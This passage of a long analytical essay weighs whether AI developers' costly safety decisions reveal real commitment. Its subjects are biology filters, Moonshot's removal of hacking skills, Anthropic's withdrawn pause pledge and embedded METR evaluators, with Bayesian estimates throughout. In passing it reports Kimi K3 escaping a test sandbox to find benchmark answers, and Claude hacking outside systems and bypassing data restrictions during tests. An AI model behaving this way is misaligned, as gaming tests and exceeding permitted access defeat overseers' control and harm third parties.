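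On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left it unusable for professional biology and drug development. Drug companies are probably among the customers who would pay most for a better model.

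Amodei says rivals sometimes use these restrictions as a selling point against Anthropic, as Constantin reported. That is plausible, but OpenAI's customers have similar complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher wrote that the company's model paused for an extra check at every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. The researcher planned to go back to Claude once their patience ran out. Another complaint was that small university labs could not get the enterprise access they needed.

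A few angry posts cannot establish which company's filter is stricter, but they do suggest that Anthropic could use the same selling point against OpenAI. Google DeepMind's safety framework also sets a threshold for help with biological weapons, but customers cannot infer from it how often Gemini will refuse a harmless question. A fair comparison would put the same few thousand ordinary biology questions to all three companies' models. Other companies are cautious about biology too. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a survey by the security nonprofit NTI, found that some companies' policies were slowing public access to AI agents that use biological tools.

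A rough calculation suggests that the initial block cost Anthropic little. Fable 5 was on sale for only about six weeks before the August update, because the government suspended it in June. Anthropic's annualised sales averaged about $58 billion that summer, so if the block reduced sales by 1%, it cost about $70 million. The continuing restriction on professional biology could cost more. If it reduces sales by 0.5%, Anthropic loses about $400 million a year at October's sales rate. Both percentages are guesses.

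The block also let Anthropic release Fable 5 sooner. The company says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until it had a more precise filter. The middle estimate for the cost of the Mythos delay is about $0.1 billion a week, so the block cost less than one extra week of waiting. It cost Anthropic money only compared with releasing the model with a looser filter.

Even an opportunistic developer had reason to avoid a looser filter. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in June. If a looser filter carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that ruined the company, avoiding that risk was worth about $97 million to its owners. But most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on other people, and a developer that ignored that harm might well dismiss so small a risk to itself.

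Anthropic has enforced its rules in unclear cases too. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) reports that the company closed accounts after finding sensitive research and attempts to conceal it, although it could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. Closing a few accounts loses almost no revenue, but wrongly banning a scientist can bring bad publicity.

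Since OpenAI also restricts uses in biology, suppose that 90% of committed developers and 75% of opportunistic ones would have released Fable 5 with safeguards this strict. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, which raises the estimated probability that the developer is committed from 30% to 34%.

### Hacking skills removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by November 4. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them or cut off individual users, so it has to limit dangerous abilities before release.

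Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at hacking as its training continued. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks. To measure the effect, it also tested a version trained without these exclusions. The test required models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported the results:

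| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the exclusions | 90.5% |

Moonshot could have released a model that scored 57.2 points more than K3, but it gave up 9.5 of those points, a sixth of the gain. That is still a sacrifice, because what a company gives up depends on its best alternative, not on what it had before. Someone who could have had a raise of $57,000 but accepts $48,000 on principle has given up $9,000.

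The size of the remaining gain matters more to potential victims. The released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which Moonshot planned to let anyone download. The exclusions doubled the released model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but that hardly hinders an attacker who can choose among many targets.

Moonshot probably lost few sales, since most customers want a coding model for ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, predicted that the model would become the top open-weight model despite the exclusions. By then it had overtaken models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

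The company also had political reasons to look careful. Besides the copying accusation, the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew scrutiny after escaping a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot also faced pressure at home. On October 16, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A week was too short to retrain a model of this size, so the published draft cannot have prompted the exclusions. Moonshot may have expected the rules, since by July Chinese officials had been talking to other companies about limiting foreign access to advanced models. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the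 draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it is unclear how much the rules would have restricted Moonshot.

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the exclusions moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, and some closed models were already better. A company behind the leaders can follow this principle without giving up much. If Moonshot caught up with the best closed models, it would have to remove much more or keep its weights private. Following the principle would then be better evidence of commitment.

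Outsiders can check only part of the account. British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The institutes could test the new model the same way, but they would need Moonshot's help to test the version without the exclusions, and the size of the sacrifice depends on how that version performs. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the 81% figure, which gave critics an obvious reason to say that it had not removed enough.

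The exclusions address misuse by hackers. They may also help slightly with control, because a model that is worse at hacking should be less able to break out of a test environment. If 60% of committed developers and 45% of opportunistic ones would have made similar exclusions, the likelihood ratio is 1.3 and the estimated probability that the developer is committed rises from 30% to 36%.

### Losses that recur and losses that shrink

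The ban on Chinese-controlled customers is an installment cost, which Anthropic pays again each year it keeps the rule, but most of the publicity came at the start. Suppose such a ban costs $250 million a year and earns $300 million in goodwill, all in the first year. An opportunistic developer would gain $50 million that year and lose $250 million in every later one, so it would announce the ban, then repeal it or stop enforcing it when people lost interest. A one-time gesture with the same cost and publicity would earn an opportunistic developer a net $50 million, so making it would not distinguish a trustworthy developer from an opportunistic one.

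Each renewal also tests the company under new conditions, such as a weak quarter or a change of management. If committed developers have a 90% chance of keeping a costly rule in any given year and opportunistic ones a 70% chance, the likelihood ratio after one year is about 1.3. After four years it is

(0.90 ÷ 0.70)⁴ = 2.7

This would raise the estimate from 30% to 54%, compared with 36% after one year. The true increase would be smaller, because the years are not independent. A company that found the rule cheap in the first year will probably find it cheap in the second, and one that has boasted about a rule may keep it to avoid embarrassment. In October 2026, thirteen months after the ban began, Amodei still included it among Anthropic's costly decisions. But an unenforced ban costs a company nothing, so outsiders would learn more from the number of accounts Anthropic had closed under the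 rule.

The cost of biological safeguards, by contrast, falls as the technology improves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared four versions of Anthropic's system and found that the newest was the hardest to defeat and the cheapest to run. Anthropic is also finding ways to serve the scientists it turned away. Its *Expanding support for scientists* describes a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations for biology research. Those organisations may become valuable customers.

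Suppose that a strict filter costs $400 million a year, and that 90% of committed developers and half of opportunistic ones would keep it. Keeping it for a year would raise the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 30% to 44%. If better technology then cut the cost by 85%, to $60 million, perhaps 85% of opportunistic developers would keep it too. Keeping the cheaper filter for a year would raise a 30% estimate only to 31%. The developer would be right to improve the filter, because refusing harmless questions protects nobody, but its safeguards would become weaker evidence of its motives.

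The ban on Chinese-controlled customers may also come to cost Anthropic less revenue as Chinese models improve, because fewer of the companies it turned away would pay for Claude even if they were allowed to. Moonshot's model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench.

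## Pause pledges withdrawn and outside evaluators admitted

Few promises could cost a developer more than a promise to stop building more powerful models whenever its safeguards fall short. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Less than seven months later, it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they find.

### A promise that is cheap until it falls due

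A pause pledge is a hand-tying commitment, because it costs the developer nothing unless a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. Suppose a four-month pause would then cost $4 billion, roughly what Anthropic would lose at its October sales rate by holding back a model that raised sales by 15%. In the original example, only a committed developer would pay that much, so keeping the pledge would be strong evidence of commitment.

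Making the pledge years earlier is weak evidence that a developer is trustworthy. If a developer sees a 2% chance that it will have to pause in the next year, the pledge's expected cost for that year is $80 million. An opportunistic developer expects to lose less because it can withdraw the pledge instead of pausing. If withdrawal would cost it $1 billion in lost trust, its expected cost is $20 million, and hiring one senior researcher who joined because of the pledge could offset that.

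Some pauses would be too expensive even for a committed developer. A year-long pause to fix the safeguards would cost about $12 billion, more than twice the $5.5 billion that the committed developer in the example would pay at most. Both types of developer might therefore break an unlimited promise to stop.

### What Anthropic changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful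 models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| | Before version 3 | Version 3.0 |
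|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic explains in a public risk report whether the benefits justify the risks |
| If rivals carry on without safeguards | Anthropic still pauses, with a narrow exception | Anthropic does not promise to pause |
| If rivals adopt strong safeguards | No difference | Anthropic promises to stay in line with its recommendations, if it is confident that rivals are doing so |
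| Safeguards for the most capable models | Promised, but largely undefined | Goals that Anthropic will grade in public but does not treat as hard commitments |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The exception in the table comes from a footnote that Anthropic added in October 2024. The footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old pledge was therefore already somewhat conditional, though most people who relied on it probably never read the footnote.

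Anthropic kept some firm promises, such as maintaining protections against biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025. But it can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and it had issued three further versions by the end of May.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the public's safety depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

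In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models now passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

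Anthropic said it had managed the 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost. It had therefore not yet faced a painful choice under the pledge when it changed it.

Other statements put more weight on competition. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as a lack of regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the story, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to change his mind when he hears the Sirens. A company that drops a pause pledge because competition is growing likewise gives up the protection at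 the time it was meant for.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, later listed the change among nine criticisms of the company, and Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility.

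### OpenAI's exception and its 20% pledge

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its safety framework saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce any change to its requirements, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

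Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. The trigger is also easy to reach. If OpenAI has five rivals and each has a 20% chance of such a release in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Under the clause, OpenAI's strictest requirements may last only until the least careful competitor catches up. But OpenAI disclosed this exception in its framework before needing to use it.

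OpenAI's most specific promise about resources did not depend on what rivals did. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied anything close to 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for chips.

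The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not make clear in its announcement whether the team would have the full 20% throughout the four years or 20% spread across them, an average of 5%. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time to meet the pledge, and it could count alignment work by other teams toward it.

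If Fortune's account is right, OpenAI's shortfall is stronger evidence against it than the withdrawn pledge is against Anthropic. OpenAI could afford the computing power, and supplying it would not have let a careless rival take the lead. Outsiders also learned of the shortfall from former staff and journalists, whereas Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge. But OpenAI's priorities changed after Altman's brief removal in November 2023, when Sutskever lost influence, so the lapse may reflect who won an internal argument more than what the company intended when it made the promise.

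### What a withdrawal reveals about motives

A committed developer would pay for a pause because it improves safety, but how much it improves safety depends on what rivals do. Suppose a pause would prevent harm that the developer values at $3 billion and bring it $2.5 billion in private gains. The developer would then pay up to $5.5 billion to pause. If pausing also let a careless competitor take the lead and cause an extra $2.5 billion of harm, the safety benefit would shrink to $0.5 billion, and the most the developer would pay would fall to $3 billion. It would then refuse a pause that cost $4 billion, as an opportunist would.

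Withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of opportunism than it looks. Suppose the initial probability that a developer is committed is 30%. If 90% of opportunistic developers in Anthropic's position would have dropped the pledge but only 10% of committed ones, the withdrawal would lower that probability to about 5%. If 60% of committed developers would have dropped it too, the probability would fall only to 22%.

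The choice between those figures depends on how much safety a developer loses by falling behind. Calvin's list includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this and some other items better. In a footnote to his November essay, he also concedes that a company can still raise standards to some extent when it is not the leader. Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, because a company that can set an example from second place gives up less by slowing down. Setting a good example would not remove the risk from a careless leader, though.

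The timing of a withdrawal is a better clue to the developer's motives. A committed developer would withdraw soon after concluding that pausing alone would do harm, whereas an opportunistic one would keep the pledge as long as possible for the sake of its reputation, then drop it shortly before it had to pause, because withdrawing would look less shameful than openly breaking the pledge.

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge when its models were close to at least one of the pledge's thresholds. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on the day its staff first got access to an early version of Mythos. The old policy had no formal threshold for hacking, Mythos's best-known danger, so that danger might not have triggered a pause, but the policy did cover models that speed up AI research. Version 3.0 sets the threshold for AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the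 average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, less than five months after the withdrawal. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic presents the same timing as a virtue, since it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels and explained why. Because the safeguards were undefined, it could instead have kept the pledge and defined them so loosely that it would never have to pause. Anthropic says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An opportunist would have found the option attractive, because few outsiders would have noticed.

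Suppose, as a rough guess, that a withdrawal so close to a threshold is twice as likely from an opportunistic developer as from a committed one, and that an open withdrawal is twice as likely from a committed one. These effects cancel out, so the estimate stays at 22%. Board papers showing when Anthropic's leaders changed their minds could shift the estimate in either direction. If they had doubted the pledge since 2024 but kept advertising it to recruits, the opportunistic explanation would become much more likely.

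A developer that withdraws a pause pledge because it cannot stop alone should also want rules that would stop everyone. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Calvin complained that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. A month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, which Mowshowitz strongly supports. Outsiders could learn more from whether Anthropic keeps to that position when Congress offers it a weaker law that would save it money.

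The argument about careless rivals is also weakest when a developer is well ahead. A company with a six-month lead can pause for two months and still be ahead. If Anthropic believes its own reasoning, it should be more willing to pause when it has such a lead than when a competitor is close, while an opportunist would find a reason to continue in both cases.

### Limits that depend on everyone else

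On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for developers to accept shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on well-behaved systems because, they said, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

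A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at tasks.

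Making such a proposal costs very little. Suppose OpenAI would be bound only if four other developers agreed, and each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing. All four would agree about 6% of the time. If slowing down together would cost OpenAI $1 billion, as in the earlier example of a race in which everyone slows, the expected cost of the proposal is about $60 million. The good publicity could easily be worth that much.

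Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei first proposed slowing it. A limit on all developers would help the leader stay ahead but also stop it from extending its lead. Karpf's larger objection is to letting the industry police itself at all.

One sentence in OpenAI's post is unconditional. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. Keeping it could one day require a greater sacrifice than any other promise in the industry. For now it has no threshold, date or outside judge, so an opportunistic developer could sign it too.

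Conditional promises could still become useful if more than one company makes them. Under version 3, Anthropic promises to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and OpenAI now says it wants shared limits. If both mean it, each may be waiting for proof about the other. If a company refused to join after its own conditions had been met, that would be strong evidence about whether to trust it. But to know that the conditions had been met, each company would need someone reliable inside the other.

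### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished models. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals.

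It started quickly. By October 15, a team from METR had begun work, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms for METR:

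- Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.
- They can use internal tools with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- They may publish their findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can demand redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and decides whether something belongs in one.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. METR fits the role better than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI and so has more reason to stay on good terms with developers. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, or 0.25% of its October sales rate.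 This is a forecast, which Anthropic could revise without breaking a contract.

The greater harm to a developer may come from what evaluators reveal. METR's November estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace was awkward for a company that was calling for a slowdown. METR also exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in the public version that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The numerical difference from 2 is trivial, but readers of the public version could not tell how close Anthropic thought it was to a figure that mattered for its own safety policy.

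The redactions limit how much outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's because METR does not profit from sales of Claude.

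Preparing for outside review can lead a developer to find its own mistakes. In July, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that the search had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic might not have found this incident if it had not been preparing to show METR the files.

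### Who can remove the evaluators

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them for writing a critical report. METR lacks that protection because no law yet requires a developer to host embedded evaluators, so Anthropic could end the arrangement if it accepted the bad publicity. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, and Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators.

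The power to remove evaluators matters because they protect the public mainly by making a secret breach more likely to be exposed. Suppose that secretly breaking a safety promise would earn a company $2 billion, and that exposure would cost it $5 billion in trust and lost business. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $0.5 billion, so an opportunistic developer breaks the promise. If evaluators raise the chance to 60%, the expected penalty rises to $3 billion, and the developer keeps the promise.

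But an opportunist could dismiss the evaluators before the breach. If dismissing them cost it $1 billion in trust and returned the chance of exposure to 10%, the total expected cost would be $1.5 billion, and the breach would be profitable again. To prevent this, dismissing them would have to cost more than $1.5 billion. A long contract with a large penalty could achieve that, as could a law or a rule that lets dismissed evaluators publish their reasons immediately.

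Access also makes hidden sacrifices easier to verify, because evaluators could check the training schedules, server plans and sales forecasts behind decisions such as the six-week delay. A company that has made a real sacrifice benefits too, because outsiders no longer have to allow for exaggeration in its account. However, the evaluators would need permission to publish such details, and companies tend to redact commercial plans.

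Outside evaluators need more than access to a model. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that they need expertise suited to the system and consistent methods, or nobody can compare their results. Evaluators must also test the software around a model, because a weaker model with better tools can outperform a stronger one.

### What other developers offer

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. xAI and the Chinese developers did not participate. The exercise covered a single month, whereas embedded evaluators can watch a model develop and notice when a company changes its plans.

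Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that promise by hiring a friendly firm for a short review, which is much easier than giving critics a desk and a staff login.

Suppose 60% of committed developers would admit evaluators on Anthropic's terms, and the rest would refuse because of the risk to trade secrets. Suppose also that 35% of opportunistic developers would admit them, for publicity or to influence future regulation. Admitting evaluators would then raise the estimated probability that a developer is committed from 30% to 42%. If a developer could not remove the evaluators or decide what they must redact, perhaps only 15% of opportunistic developers would accept. The estimate would then rise to 63%, even if the share of committed developers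 accepting stayed at 60%.

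## How to weigh a company's whole record

A large company makes so many decisions that its admirers and critics can all find examples to support their views. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine acts that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's claims about safety. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer and cost the company commercially. Readers can't simply add up either list, because many of the items are related and each man chose his own examples.

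### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin wrote after Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Constantin reported that Calvin thought the company's defence of the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list and summarises Amodei's answers.

| What Calvin criticised | How Amodei answered |
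|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slower pace |
| The withdrawn pause pledge; a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models | Necessary flexibility |
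| A letter to Congress, later walked back, that played down hacking by Claude; the comment that "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei's own list includes the Mythos delay, the strict biology filters, the Pentagon dispute and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. The other five items are support for California's Senate Bill 53, support for export controls on AI chips, long reports on models and their risks, the June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

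Amodei conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, and that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism. Calvin acknowledged that the draft bill also contained good provisions. But Amodei still thought his own list far outweighed Calvin's.

Mowshowitz, who considers the sacrifices substantial but partly forced, argues that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks good if careful work and concern for safety are enough to solve the technical problems. If the problems are much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads.

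The first four items on Calvin's list are weak evidence about motives. Amodei believes that a developer can raise the industry's standards far more effectively if it is one of the leaders, and a committed developer with that belief would buy as many chips as an opportunistic one. Someone who thinks the belief is wrong has a good reason to oppose Anthropic's strategy, but not to doubt the company's sincerity.

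The letter to Congress is more informative. In it, Anthropic wrote that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. That explanation suited the company, and it concerned the danger Anthropic says it worries about most.

### The five other sacrifices

Amodei says that Anthropic backed Senate Bill 53 when that was "politically perilous", and that it argued for a stronger version than passed. Complying required little extra from a company that already published a safety framework, but the political risk was more serious. 404 Media reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, mocked a prominent Democratic donor for defending Anthropic, and that Elon Musk joined in. Anthropic responded to such attacks with a statement stressing its agreement with the administration and its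 federal work, including the $200 million military contract.

Suppose that backing the law raised the chance of losing $700 million in federal business by 10 percentage points, for an expected cost of $70 million. If keeping a senior researcher was worth $20 million, as assumed for the Pentagon dispute, then keeping four who admired the company's stance would have covered that cost. The law also binds Anthropic's competitors, which is another private gain.

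Anthropic's support for export controls put it at odds with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", and Anthropic responded by restating its support for the controls (Fortune, 2025). If the dispute raised the price of Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals by 0.1%, Anthropic would pay an extra $500 million. This estimate is probably too high, since Anthropic also gets computing power from Amazon and Google.

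The controls on American chips also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Anthropic's argument that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without those chips. If the controls protected 1% of Anthropic's October sales rate for a year, they would be worth $0.8 billion to it, so an opportunistic developer could support them too. Anthropic's support is slightly better evidence of trustworthiness than this suggests because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has been dropping its own support.

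The reports on models and their risks take staff time and cause some embarrassment. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact, and it briefed the White House.

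Such reports would cost $50 million a year if 50 people worked on them at $1 million each. In return, the company can present bad news in its own words before somebody else discovers it. This report also came two weeks after OpenAI admitted similar behaviour by its agents, when another admission was likely to do less damage. OpenAI also publishes such reports, so they do little to separate the two companies.

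The June essay supported giving the government power to block dangerous models. Publishing it cost Anthropic nothing directly, though supporting regulation attracted critics. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei had posted a long defence of his approach after the investor Gavin Baker attacked it on a podcast. A proposal becomes expensive only if it changes the law. If the essay had a 5% chance of producing a law that would delay $1 billion of Anthropic's sales, its expected cost was at most $50 million.

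Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that under the company's draft bill, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He thought the bill read as if the company's business interests had won.

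Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government must be able to block a model first and argue later, as it did with Fable 5 in June. He also objected that the developer would pick the evaluator the government relied on. Cimino defended the need for a court because officials might abuse the power to block models, but he agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the power was never used. He also said that Anthropic would revise the section overriding state laws. If a weak federal law displaced a stricter state law, Anthropic would save money, so the essay could easily save the company more than it cost.

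The gift to the public benefit fund is far larger than anything else on the list. Anthropic was worth about $965 billion in June, so a 5% gift would be worth about $48 billion. *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion in November, which would make the gift worth $75 billion. The company could hope for goodwill before it sold shares to the public and gentler treatment by politicians worried about concentrated wealth, but those benefits would have to add about 5% to its value to cover the gift.

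A net cost of that size would normally be strong evidence, but the gift does not make any model safer. It is also in stock, so Anthropic has as much cash for chips and training as before. All the shareholders bear the cost, so the executives who made the decision bear only part of it. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will share wealth, but that is only loosely related to whether they would stop a profitable model.

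| Sacrifice | Rough cost before gains | Plausible private gain | Likely net cost | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Senate Bill 53 | $70 million | Recruitment; rules that also bind rivals | Around zero | 1.3 |
| Support for export controls | Up to $500 million | Weaker Chinese competitors | Negative | 1.1 |
| Long risk reports | $50 million a year, plus embarrassment | Control over how bad news comes out | Small | 1.2 |
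| June essay | Up to $50 million | Influence over the law | Zero or negative | 1.0 |
| 5% of the company's stock | At least $48 billion | Goodwill before the share sale | Tens of billions | 1.3 |

### Acts that share a motive

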